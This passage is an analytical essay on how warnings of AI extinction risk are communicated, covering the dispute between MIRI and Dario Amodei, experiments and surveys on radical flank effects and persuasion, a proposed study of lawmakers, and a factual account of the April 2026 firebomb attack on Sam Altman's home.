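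Other people do treat the field as one group. Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI, said on Liron Shapira's podcast that he dislikes the word "doomer" but sympathises with journalists who need a quick name for people their readers know little about. He was speaking for himself, in the episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. A single name makes it easy to lump different views together. Opponents who notice the variety can still find it inconvenient. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer people who told them that the work of their company, Mechanize, would destroy the world, but complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". A critic who can't find such a text is likely to answer the best-known work and treat it as representative.

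Scott Alexander believes MIRI has put people off. During his argument with Bensinger in spring 2026, he said he often met people who had lost interest in AI risk after encountering MIRI and took it seriously only after reading something he had written. He blamed MIRI for framing its arguments badly and misjudging how audiences would hear them, not for being honest. He thought this also explained why Amodei's writing about risk can seem to contradict itself, because Amodei was trying to say that the danger was serious while signalling that he was not "one of those MIRI people".

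Buck Shlegeris thought Alexander was blaming MIRI far too much. He said that Amodei's core audience had never heard of MIRI, and that many people find it implausible that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years. Alexander replied that stereotypes of "doomers" come partly from the real behaviour of MIRI and PauseAI, and that Amodei had an understandable reason to keep his distance.

Suppose that only 10 of 100 congressional aides have heard of MIRI. Then at most 10 can refuse to listen to moderates because of it. If another 40 have picked up the stereotype from headlines or podcasts, the limit rises to 50. Shlegeris was counting people who know the organisation, and Alexander people who know the stereotype, but neither knew how many there were.

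The people Alexander meets are also a skewed sample. He hears from people he won over, but those MIRI convinced have no reason to thank him, and those it repelled for good are unlikely to get in touch. His experience shows that MIRI has put off some people who might have listened, but not whether it has put off more than it has persuaded. Shapira's experience supports the other side. He says about three quarters of ordinary people nod along when he suggests that AI might go rogue and kill everybody. But nodding doesn't commit them to anything, and he admits that many see the danger as a drama that isn't quite real.

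Shlegeris objects to MIRI's influence because he thinks that MIRI is wrong about the size of the risk, that this error leads it to unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations, and that it is in some ways incompetent at communicating. He does not mind that it openly says the risk is high. If he is right, MIRI would gain little by stating the same arguments more softly.

### Amodei's explanation of the backlash

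Amodei made a broader complaint in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He said their language was reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that they "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them".

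He said it was clear even then that a backlash would follow and that the issue would become culturally polarised and therefore gridlocked. By 2025, politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although he believed the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023.

Amodei concluded that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple rules that impose the least burden necessary. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would eventually need to do much more, but he first wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger, with enough detail to write rules that might work. He thought that until then people should campaign for limited rules while finding out whether the evidence supported stronger ones.

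The order of events fits Amodei's account, since the drastic demands came before the change of mood. But near the end of the essay he also blamed the gridlock on money, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and this made it hard to impose any restraint at all. Anthropic had asked for export controls on chips and for what he called judicious regulation, and American policymakers had largely rejected even those. So by his own account, a company that had kept a sober tone throughout met much the same resistance. The drastic demands may still have made things worse by giving politicians an excuse, but readers can't tell from the essay how much.

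In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected Amodei's explanation of the backlash. He thought it came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, whose own language was far more sensational. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen had called AI the Philosopher's Stone. Mowshowitz thought the passage of time also contributed, because people were treating their survival so far as proof that the danger was overblown. He found it ironic that the head of a company named Anthropic complained that other people's language sounded like religion or science fiction, in an essay that opens with a scene from the film *Contact*.

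Mowshowitz accepted that campaigners had made mistakes. He had said at the time that the 2023 pause letter was a mistake and that several proposed laws set their computing thresholds for covered models too low. But he thought most campaigners had been extraordinarily restrained, and that with enough restraint nobody hears the warning. Amodei, for example, wrote of "autonomy risks" instead of writing that AI might take over or that everyone might die, and Mowshowitz thought this made it easy for unwilling readers to ignore him.

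MIRI's staff objected that Amodei had misdescribed them. Stewart put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at between 60 and 90 per cent, and the chance of disaster if someone built it with current methods at over 90 per cent. Most of his optimism came from the hope that nobody would build it. He said that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would be relaxing. He agreed that telling people nothing could be done would be self-fulfilling, but denied that people were saying this. Bensinger thought "self-fulfilling" better described Amodei's own claim that authoritarian countries could not be persuaded to stop, since governments that believe this will not try to persuade them.

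They also objected to Amodei's summary of their technical argument. He wrote that the pessimistic case assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal, whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motives. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky said he had used examples with one goal, such as making paperclips, only because they are easier to explain. He argued that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous, because power is useful for nearly any set of goals.

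MIRI's staff are right that "inevitable" misdescribes their position. The op-ed said that survival was possible in principle, and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If". Although Amodei could answer that he had social media accounts in mind, he linked doomerism to the argument that training will lead powerful AI to seek power, which is close enough to MIRI's that readers would make the connection. Stewart pointed out that because Amodei named no one, nobody could properly defend themselves. None of this shows what caused the backlash, since an organisation can be misquoted and still have put people off.

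Stewart also said that Amodei was adding to the backlash he warned about. Calling people quasi-religious in a widely read essay makes it easier for others to dismiss them.

### Quoting a drastic line against a modest bill

The op-ed's sentence about airstrikes is the obvious candidate for this kind of harm. Opponents have used it against people who never endorsed it, which shows that they find it useful but not that it led any legislator to vote against a safety bill they would otherwise have supported.

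Amodei's own warning against doomerism provides a clearer example. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, welcomed the warning in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) and applied it to state laws. He criticised proposals in Utah and Washington that would require companies to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI companion. These proposals have nothing to do with extinction, but Frazier hoped that states would listen to people like Amodei and move past "doomer-driven reactionary laws".

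Frazier also complained that members of Congress had asked him about exaggerated claims, such as that entire jobs would disappear immediately. He cited this as a sign that they had not learned to avoid doomerism. Yet Amodei predicts in a footnote to the same essay that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Stewart's complaint therefore had some basis. Frazier, who opposed modest laws, found a label for them in a moderate's essay and did not need to quote Yudkowsky. People who favour caution could reply that the label is damaging only because drastic speakers gave it a bad name. But Frazier's main objections were that nobody knew whether the reminders would work, and that many of these laws had no expiry date and little provision for measuring their effects. He could have made both points even if no one had ever predicted extinction.

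Opponents can also answer the most drastic proposal and ignore the others. The day after Amodei and the other company leaders called for a slower pace, Speaker Mike Johnson went on two television programmes to oppose a moratorium and warn about China, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, but Sanders had called for a ban on superintelligence, so Johnson may have been answering a real proposal rather than distorting a milder one. He also said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility, which is a reason to reject mild laws as well as strict ones.

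### Warnings that do not come true

How much a quiet decade should damage a forecaster depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener can't decide between a forecaster who expects a catastrophe within ten years and a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. The listener gives each an even chance of being right. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The same odds calculation that applied to SB 1047 gives these results:

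| Forecaster's estimate for the decade | Chance the listener now gives the forecaster of being right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade could therefore remain almost as credible after a decade without catastrophe, at least to listeners who reason this way. Someone who had announced near-certain death by a given year would lose nearly all credibility once that year passed. This is a reason to be careful about sounding certain, but not to avoid the word "extinction".

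Many of the starkest warnings have no date. Yudkowsky warned in a TIME op-ed that everyone would die if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, so the years before anyone builds one do not count against his warning. Listeners may forget the condition, though, and remember only the prediction that everyone would die. Barnett and colleagues also criticize warnings that cannot be proved wrong, calling such stories unfalsifiable in their title. A speaker who leaves out dates to avoid being wrong gives sceptics less reason to believe the warning.

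Moderates run the same risk. Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", which he defined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks, could be one to two years away, though it could also be much further off. Mowshowitz noted that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere, and worried that people would say Amodei had made a stupid prediction if such a system did not exist by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance that it would exist by then at under 10 per cent. Amodei's modest policy requests would not protect him from this criticism, because it would be about his forecast of what AI can do.

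So far the public has not reacted as if it were tired of false alarms. Three and a half years after the op-ed, Coxon's warning spread further than any earlier one, and polling soon afterwards found widespread fear for human survival. But AI had kept getting more capable, and break-ins by AI over the summer of 2026 made the old warnings seem more relevant. If progress had stalled in 2024, people might well have come to mock the same warnings. The polls also reveal little about officials, some of whom may have stopped listening years ago.

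### Whether moderation prevents attack

Companies and investors fought SB 1047 hard, even though it would mostly have required annual safety reports. This suggests that drastic statements don't give opponents most of their material, since modest proposals from careful speakers should otherwise have an easier time. Campaigners can also disagree about whether a proposal is excessive or barely adequate. Mowshowitz considered the bill remarkably surgical already, but he says that even Anthropic used arguments for surgical intervention against it.

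The laws that came afterwards are better evidence for caution. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to be more open about safety, and Amodei notes that they exempt any company with annual revenue under $500 million. In California, a narrower bill thus passed after a broader one had failed. But AI had become more capable by then, and legislators had already debated the subject once, so the narrower drafting can't be the only reason it passed. Frazier reports that start-ups still dispute whether the exemption spares them the cost of complying.

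Amodei's November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is a more recent test. He opposed a general pause. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on how companies build it. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

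The White House adviser David Sacks called this "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarised reporting by Axios. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that established companies can burden smaller rivals. J.D. Vance had made a similar complaint about AI regulation years earlier.

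Other reactions were mixed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, told readers of the conservative National Review that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic in pleading for strict limits on the same day. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. If Anthropic chose the delay for safety reasons, that is weak evidence against the charge that Amodei only wants to hold back his competitors. But agreement among the biggest companies gives anyone inclined to suspect a cartel more reason to do so.

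Sacks had raised different objections earlier in the autumn. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm over AI was "becoming a panic". Saunders reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Sacks told the companies to go ahead, since they were the frontier. In October he objected to a draft safety bill written by Anthropic, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but he expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

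Only the remark about panic concerned how frightened people sounded. The objection to the threshold was about drafting, and Mowshowitz, who is on the other side of the debate, had made a similar criticism of earlier bills. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, for example, a training run that costs $80 million today would cost $20 million in four years, and many more start-ups could afford it.

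For comparison, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced an openly drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. A week later Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), saying it contained some of the most radical interventions in the history of American legislation. The table lists the proposals roughly from mildest to most drastic.

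| Proposal | What it would require | Objection from opponents |
|---|---|---|
| State bills on AI companions, 2026 | Regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI | Nobody has shown that the reminders work |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Roughly, annual safety reports | Slightly too controversial to survive, in the view of one of its own drafters |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Safety rules for models above a computing threshold | It would eventually cover start-ups |
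| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Audits, a wait between models, possible government power to block training | Regulatory capture |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence | Authoritarianism |

Every proposal in the table met opposition, so asking for less does not prevent attacks. It may still reduce how many people join in or how many votes they change, but the table doesn't measure either. Nobody presented the same plan to Congress in both Amodei's language and Yudkowsky's. Amodei's plan was also not very mild. In January he had called even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by November he was suggesting that the government could stop a company from training a model. Sacks may have been reacting to the size of the request, even though it fell short of a pause.

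The objections also depend on who is speaking. Few people would accuse MIRI of trying to protect its market share, but it is easy to accuse one of the industry's biggest companies of doing so. Moderate executives and radical nonprofits are open to different objections, which they cannot remove by changing their tone. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry leaders' September warnings as running into political intransigence. By October, Washington saw those leaders as "a monumental political liability", as Curi (2026) put it in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

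Moderation may mainly change the kind of objection a proposal meets. Anthropic's drafters could answer Sacks's October complaint by raising the threshold or exempting small companies, and he had said that some of their ideas might then be reasonable. Sanders and Casar would have to give up their ban to satisfy someone who thinks a ban is authoritarian.

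## What experiments and surveys show about radical messages

Nobody can observe how a modest AI bill would have fared in Washington if no one had ever demanded a shutdown, but experiments can help estimate the effect of such demands. Researchers randomly divide participants into two sets, tell only one set about a radical group, then describe the same moderate group to everyone and compare the two sets' answers. They have done this for animal rights and climate campaigns, but hardly at all for AI.

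### Contrast and contamination

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984. Radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, an effect called *contrast*. They can also harm moderates through *contamination*, which psychologists call assimilation, when people who dislike the radicals decide that the whole movement is like them. Both effects can occur in the same audience, in which case a survey measures only their net effect. In *Explaining the Joke*, a supporter of a pause argues that fringe AI groups produce only contrast.

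Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations such as the NAACP as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest. But it is hard to separate cause from effect in historical evidence like this. Radicals may turn to drastic methods because the moderates are already winning most of the support.

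Haines explains in his encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical generally depends on how legitimate its objectives, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders. Most experiments have tested people's reactions to tactics such as blocking roads and breaking windows. Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed was drastic in its objective and rhetoric but involved no such tactics.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

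*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which 2,772 people each read about two campaign groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics independently and kept the second group moderate throughout.

In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its activists either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

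Destructive tactics by the radical group increased support for the moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. These effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. People also thought the moderate group's own tactics were less radical, although its description hadn't changed, as would be expected if they were judging it by contrast with the radical group.

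Drastic demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The table gives the average support for the second group in all four conditions.

| First group's demand and tactics | Support for moderates, animal rights (out of 7) | Support for moderates, climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild demand, peaceful | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Drastic demand, peaceful | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Mild demand, destructive | 5.32 | 73.5 |
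| Drastic demand, destructive | 5.17 | 72.8 |

A peaceful group with a drastic demand is the closest match to MIRI. Compared with a peaceful group with a mild demand, it raised support for the moderates by 0.22 points in one experiment and by 1.8 points out of 100 in the climate experiment. If the conditions had about equal numbers of people, the margins of error are roughly 0.3 and 4 points, so the true effects could be zero or slightly negative. The experiments therefore don't confirm that calling for a shutdown makes milder laws more popular. But they are some evidence that a drastic demand doesn't greatly reduce support for the moderates, because a loss of more than about 2 points out of 100 would be hard to reconcile with the climate result.

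The radicals themselves lost a lot of support. In the animal experiment, people rated the first group 4.46 when its demand was mild and 2.53 when it was drastic. Destructive tactics lowered its rating about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99. If people react to demands about AI the same way, MIRI's demands would mainly reduce support for MIRI. The drop might be smaller than in the experiment, since giving up meat would change most people's daily lives and a halt to frontier AI would not.

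The op-ed could also count as a tactic, however, and not only as a demand. Simpson and colleagues treated advocating violence against farmers as a tactic, and *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier paper, counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. A reader who took Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence as a call for violence might react to it as they would to an extreme tactic. Judging by the 2022 experiments, such a reader would think worse of Yudkowsky but slightly better of his moderate colleagues.

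Simpson and colleagues warned that their method may have favoured contrast, because participants read about the moderates within minutes of reading about the radicals, when the difference was obvious. Someone who hears about the moderates a month later may remember only a vague dislike of people who worry about AI. Nobody in the experiments was trying to link the two groups, either. The researchers thought opponents could cancel or even reverse the benefit to moderates by convincing the public that the groups were really one. They also thought moderates could increase the benefit by openly distancing themselves from the radicals. Amodei's attack on "doomerism" may have been unfair to MIRI, but it roughly fits that strategy.

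### What disruptive protest does to a cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, found that movements lost support when they used more extreme protest tactics. They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. Participants read about protests over issues such as animal rights, abortion and Donald Trump. When protesters blocked highways or vandalised property, participants thought them immoral, felt less connected to the movement and supported it less. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2022 experiments. The findings are compatible because the 2020 experiments measured support for the movement that used the tactics, while the 2022 experiments measured support for moderate groups with the same cause.

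A real protest gave similar results. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

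The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, so that rise alone proves little. The researchers therefore looked at changes in individual people's views and found that each one-point rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a rise of only 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth. The people whose awareness rose may simply have followed the climate news more closely that week. Greater awareness did not go with more support for climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but this could easily have been chance.

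Social Change Lab ran that survey. Its founder, James Özden, co-wrote the paper and had worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, according to the lab's later funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. This is a reason to want someone else to replicate the survey.

The largest experiment on the question found no such benefit for the moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a test in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. More extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

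The results of smaller studies fall in between. In two experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), 178 Australian students and 511 British adults thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but no worse of the wider movement or its cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested how a radical flank affected a British campaign for sustainable catering at a university and an American one against fracking. It increased support for the moderates in the British case, but in the American one its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

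The audience's politics may explain some of the disagreement. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. In the 30 days after heavy coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to the moderates than the researchers otherwise expected. Comments on left-leaning news sites did too, but comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. None of the gains lasted over longer periods.

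Many American politicians in both parties were worried about AI in autumn 2026, so the German result might not apply to them yet. But if voters came to see a ban as a left-wing cause because Bernie Sanders proposed it, moderates could gain support among Democrats while losing the Republicans they need to pass a bill.

### What warnings of extinction do to beliefs

Research on messages about AI has mostly tested warnings that propose no remedy. Critics concerned with present harms, such as bias and misinformation, have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control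 group read nothing.

In two of the experiments, the existential items raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. One experiment found weak evidence that people considered present harms less serious after reading about extinction, but a larger one found no effect. Participants in every condition still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

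This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for people who read a few headlines. It doesn't show whether lawmakers with limited time would spend it on extinction instead of deepfakes. The headlines were also written in the style of the New York Times, which is far from the op-ed's.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested much blunter material. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, before and after a talk by Nate Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a moderated conversation and questions. Respondents were asked to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

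Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by just one. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their estimates. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight kept theirs the same.

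So a blunt case doesn't automatically repel newcomers who are willing to listen to it. But these listeners had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and no comparison group heard a cautious talk. Some may also have given a higher number because they felt the speaker wanted one. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, though he and Kestin list most of these limits. They didn't ask listeners whether they supported a shutdown, so someone could have left more frightened and still opposed to one.

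*Effective AI Outreach* reports a similar pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and they can usually tell what answer the researcher hopes for. These samples are larger than the group of four friends who read the op-ed in 2023, but again nobody read a calmer version for comparison.

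### What moves people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people usually believe warnings about extinction but do nothing about them. They say this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and can't easily picture themselves in the scenario. Based on message tests with 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or run communications, so they know the problem at first hand but also have their own methods to promote.

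In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a larger randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the index at 100, job losses scored 58, and extinction scored lowest at 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

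The post concludes that campaigners should start with harms close to home. It compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march, and people have obvious reasons to care about what gets built next to their homes.

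PauseAI's experience with artists suggests the opposite, since they were already angry about generative AI but took no interest in the group's material. People angry about a nearby harm may join a campaign about that harm without moving on to others. Social Change Lab's petition asked for AI regulation in general, so the trial can't show whether people who signed out of concern for the environment would also support a halt to superintelligence.

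The trial is evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction will build a mass movement. It is less relevant to briefing lawmakers, which requires only a few hundred people to take the danger seriously. The post's author praises ControlAI for doing this. Because the trial compared harms, a speaker who applies its findings by talking about power bills might be dropping the extinction risk altogether, which is what Soares and Leahy object to.

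Experiments that test persuasive messages usually find small effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten popular messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. A campaigner who expects one op-ed to transform or ruin public opinion expects far more than most messages achieve.

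### Whether the public finds these views radical

Polls suggest that ordinary people do not find some blunt statements very radical. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about that year's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70 per cent agreed, against about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A Gallup poll cited in the LessWrong post found that, by October 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. According to Social Change Lab's funding proposal, polls consistently find majorities in favour of pausing risky AI research.

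By Haines's definition, a view that most listeners consider legitimate isn't radical, so warning about the danger may not cause a flank effect among the public. Proposing a drastic remedy is more likely to cause one. Someone who tells a pollster they would accept slower progress has not agreed to a worldwide ban, much less to airstrikes on countries that break it. Someone can also consider preventing extinction a global priority while thinking extinction very unlikely.

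Public concern doesn't always grow as more people speak out. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The figures come from surveys of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, and predate Coxon's resignation. Blaming the fall on too much talk of extinction is hard to square with how widespread fear of extinction was in America that October, after the most prominent warning yet. Differences in wording and country may account for much of the gap between the two results.

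### Lawmakers, funders and recruits

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to PauseAI, or to Stop AI, a group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Nobody has repeated the 2022 flank experiments with AI groups. A repeat that sampled the general public would still leave out the people whom critics of blunt statements worry about most.

Lawmakers are the obvious gap in this evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, a paper on whether countries would agree to a moratorium, notes that public concern about AI can change the debate without changing policy. Senators may respond to radical messages differently from the public, since they have advisers, donors and party leaders to consider and may have met both MIRI and its critics. Researchers can survey officials, and *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from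 2022 and 2023. But officials might not admit in a survey that they had refused someone a meeting because of a radical.

Funders' reactions are harder to study because AI safety has depended heavily on one foundation. Haines could add up the decisions of many civil rights donors, but averages from other movements don't show how a single foundation will respond to a group whose tone it dislikes.

The field also needs a small number of very able recruits, and ordinary surveys include few of them. Suppose one person in a thousand could become a useful alignment researcher. A survey of 3,000 people would include about three of them, so a message could repel most of the public and still inspire all three, or the reverse. *Go Mobilize*, an EA Forum study of what protests against genetically modified crops can teach AI campaigners, warns that confrontational methods could alienate allies inside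 the AI companies, but none of the experiments tested this.

Hardly any of these studies lasted long, either. The survey on Just Stop Oil covered about two weeks, and most experiments took minutes. The German study covered years of news articles and comments, but not votes or laws.

### A study that could come closer to an answer

The public half of a better study would use real statements about AI and vary their elements independently. The statements would put the risk of extinction at either 10 or 90 per cent, ask for either safety reports or a worldwide shutdown, and either mention airstrikes or leave them out. Two weeks later, all participants would read the same modest proposal from a different group, and half would also read an opponent's article treating the two groups as one. The delay and the article would allow contamination to occur, which the 2022 design did not.

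Researchers have already used most of the methods the new study would need. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial that showed people real news reports about protests, with widely read reports more likely to be chosen. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes another trial, in which researchers worked with Extinction Rebellion to test messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users and measured how the public engaged with local events. If answers varied as much as in the 2022 climate experiment, the new study would need about 800 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference of 4 points out of 100, and about 3,100 to detect 2 points.

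The other half would involve lawmakers. A group such as ControlAI could randomly assign offices to receive a blunt briefing, a cautious one, or none until the following year. A month later, a separate moderate organisation would ask every office for a meeting about the same modest bill. If offices given the blunt briefing refused more often than those given the cautious one, this would be direct evidence of contamination. If they accepted more often, Soares would have much stronger support for his argument than the endorsements of his book.

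The difficulty is that there are so few lawmakers. For a yes-or-no result, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is roughly

4 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the usual share of offices that accept a meeting and *n* is the number of offices in each group. Congress has 535 voting members, or about 178 for each of the three groups. If a fifth of offices normally accept, the trial could detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points, and real effects may well be smaller. With all of America's roughly 7,400 state legislators, it could detect about 3 points. But state legislators can't ratify a treaty, and lawmakers talk to each other, so some in the cautious group would soon hear the blunt message anyway.

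The briefers would also have to be honest. If people who privately want a shutdown gave the cautious briefing and hid their view, they would be doing what Leahy and Gabe accused the field of doing. The organisers could instead recruit speakers who favour milder laws, but then the two groups of offices would meet different people, and a moderate might do better than a radical just by being more charming. Using many speakers on each side would reduce that problem.

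Even a trial like this would measure only the effect of briefings, which reach one office at a time. An op-ed or a resignation reaches the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. Researchers could at most survey the same lawmakers' offices every few months, so that they have answers from before the next public warning.

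## Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

Surveys and trials measure how people respond to a message on average, so they would not detect one listener in many millions who responded by trying to kill someone. In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police found he was carrying an essay about human extinction. Supporters of the AI industry said people who warn of extinction had helped cause the attack.

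### The firebomb of 10 April

In *Criminal Complaint*, sworn to obtain an arrest warrant, Villalobos (2026) gives the FBI's account of the attack. She alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

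He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He added that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

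Moreno-Gama was a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston. He published six long posts on the newsletter site Substack between January and March, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). In "A Eulogy for Man", he compared building advanced AI to inviting conquest by a stronger civilisation, and blamed the decision on "a few insecure men at the top". He ended by praising the Martyr, who dies for ideas, and the Warrior, who is also willing to kill for them.

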